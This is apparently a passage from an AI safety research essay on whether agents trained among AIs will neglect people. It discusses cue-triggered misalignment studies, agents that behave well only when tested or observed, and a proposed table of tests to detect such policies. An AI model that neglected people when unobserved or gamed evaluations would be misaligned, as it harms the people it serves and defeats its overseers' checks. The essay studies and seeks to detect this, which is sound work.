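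Lo and Zhao examine what happens as AI systems need people less. In their model, a failure sometimes hits every copy of a system at once, and people then restore the systems that have served them well, so helping people acts as insurance. If such failures occur in 2% of generations and helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, selection stops favouring help once the systems' capacity to restore themselves reaches about a fifth of people's. This holds even if people always choose the right systems to restore. People may also stop choosing carefully, because everyone benefits from well-behaved systems while only some bear the burden of checking them. The model is theoretical, with no experimental support, and the exact threshold depends on its assumptions. Still, it gives a reason not to rely on AI systems' present dependence on people.

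### Is it simpler to cooperate with everyone?

An optimist could reply that the inclusive policy has an advantage the reward doesn't show. A discriminating agent has to learn how to cooperate and also when not to. If learning this distinction is a disadvantage equivalent to k points of reward, the discriminating policy wins only when

p × (g − cL) > k

With g − cL = 0.15 and k = 0.01, training would favour neglecting people only if they appeared in more than about 7% of episodes. Simplicity would therefore protect people best where they are rare, and it would determine whether systems trained only with other AIs cooperate with people.

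Jagadeesh and colleagues offer some indirect support. When they rewarded a model for good conduct only in conversations about health, it improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. It had apparently learned something more general than how to behave in medical conversations.

But models can also learn to behave differently in response to a small cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model then gave no harmful or hostile answers to a standard set of general questions. When the researchers changed the topic of one question from a boring road trip to a boring fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. It still gave misaligned answers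 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled the code training, about ten times the rate without that cue.

In these experiments, the training data linked bad behaviour to the cue, whereas training among AI agents contains no examples of people being treated worse, so the experiments don't refute the optimist. But they suggest that k is small once such examples exist, and a person's messages probably differ from an agent's by more than the word "fishing". It therefore seems reasonable to hope that simplicity will protect people if they are absent from training, but it seems unlikely to protect them much if training rewards neglecting them.

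### Tests that would separate the two policies

Several tests could distinguish an inclusive agent from a discriminating one, and from one that neglects people only when it can get away with it. Each would use the same task and the same partner messages, except where the comparison is with live human partners:

| Test | Inclusive policy | Discriminating policy |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the partner's label, and vary whether anyone could discover neglect | Helps in all four conditions | Helps AI partners in both, but neglects people at least when nobody could find out |
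| Raise the cost of helping step by step | Stops helping people and AI partners at about the same cost | Stops helping people at a lower cost |
| Reveal halfway through that the partner is human | Carries on as before | Helps less after the reveal |
| Train further with AI partners only | Treats people as before, if it is stable | Neglects people from the start |

In the first test, an agent that cooperates only under threat would neglect both kinds of partner when nobody could find out. The second test shows how much a person's interests count compared with an AI agent's, which is a more precise measure than a yes-or-no choice. The last test needs the control suggested earlier, a copy that trains alone for just as long. If only the copy with AI partners cooperates less with people after training, the partners are the more likely cause.

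Researchers could also compare how an agent treats simulated and real people. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) contains ready-made pairs of prompts, such as one saying that the model is talking to a real user and another saying that it is talking to an AI evaluator. An inclusive agent should help equally after both, while an agent that has learned to cooperate only with simulations would help less after the real-user prompt. Some of these tests should use live human partners, since a model may not believe the prompt.

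A discriminating agent that recognises a test could also pass it by behaving well only while being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) checks for this by comparing how often Beam, a language model, mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. It warns that the model may notice a test without saying so. To judge how realistic its test scenarios are, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses records of the institute's staff working with a coding agent. Similar records from mixed teams would show what ordinary requests from colleagues look like.

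The tests also need many trials. Dubiński and colleagues found that 0.41% of answers were misaligned after harmless training. If an agent neglected people at that rate, researchers would need about 730 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They should repeat the tests throughout any later training, because calculations by Brennan and colleagues suggest that neglect could first appear long before the agent's usual behaviour changes.
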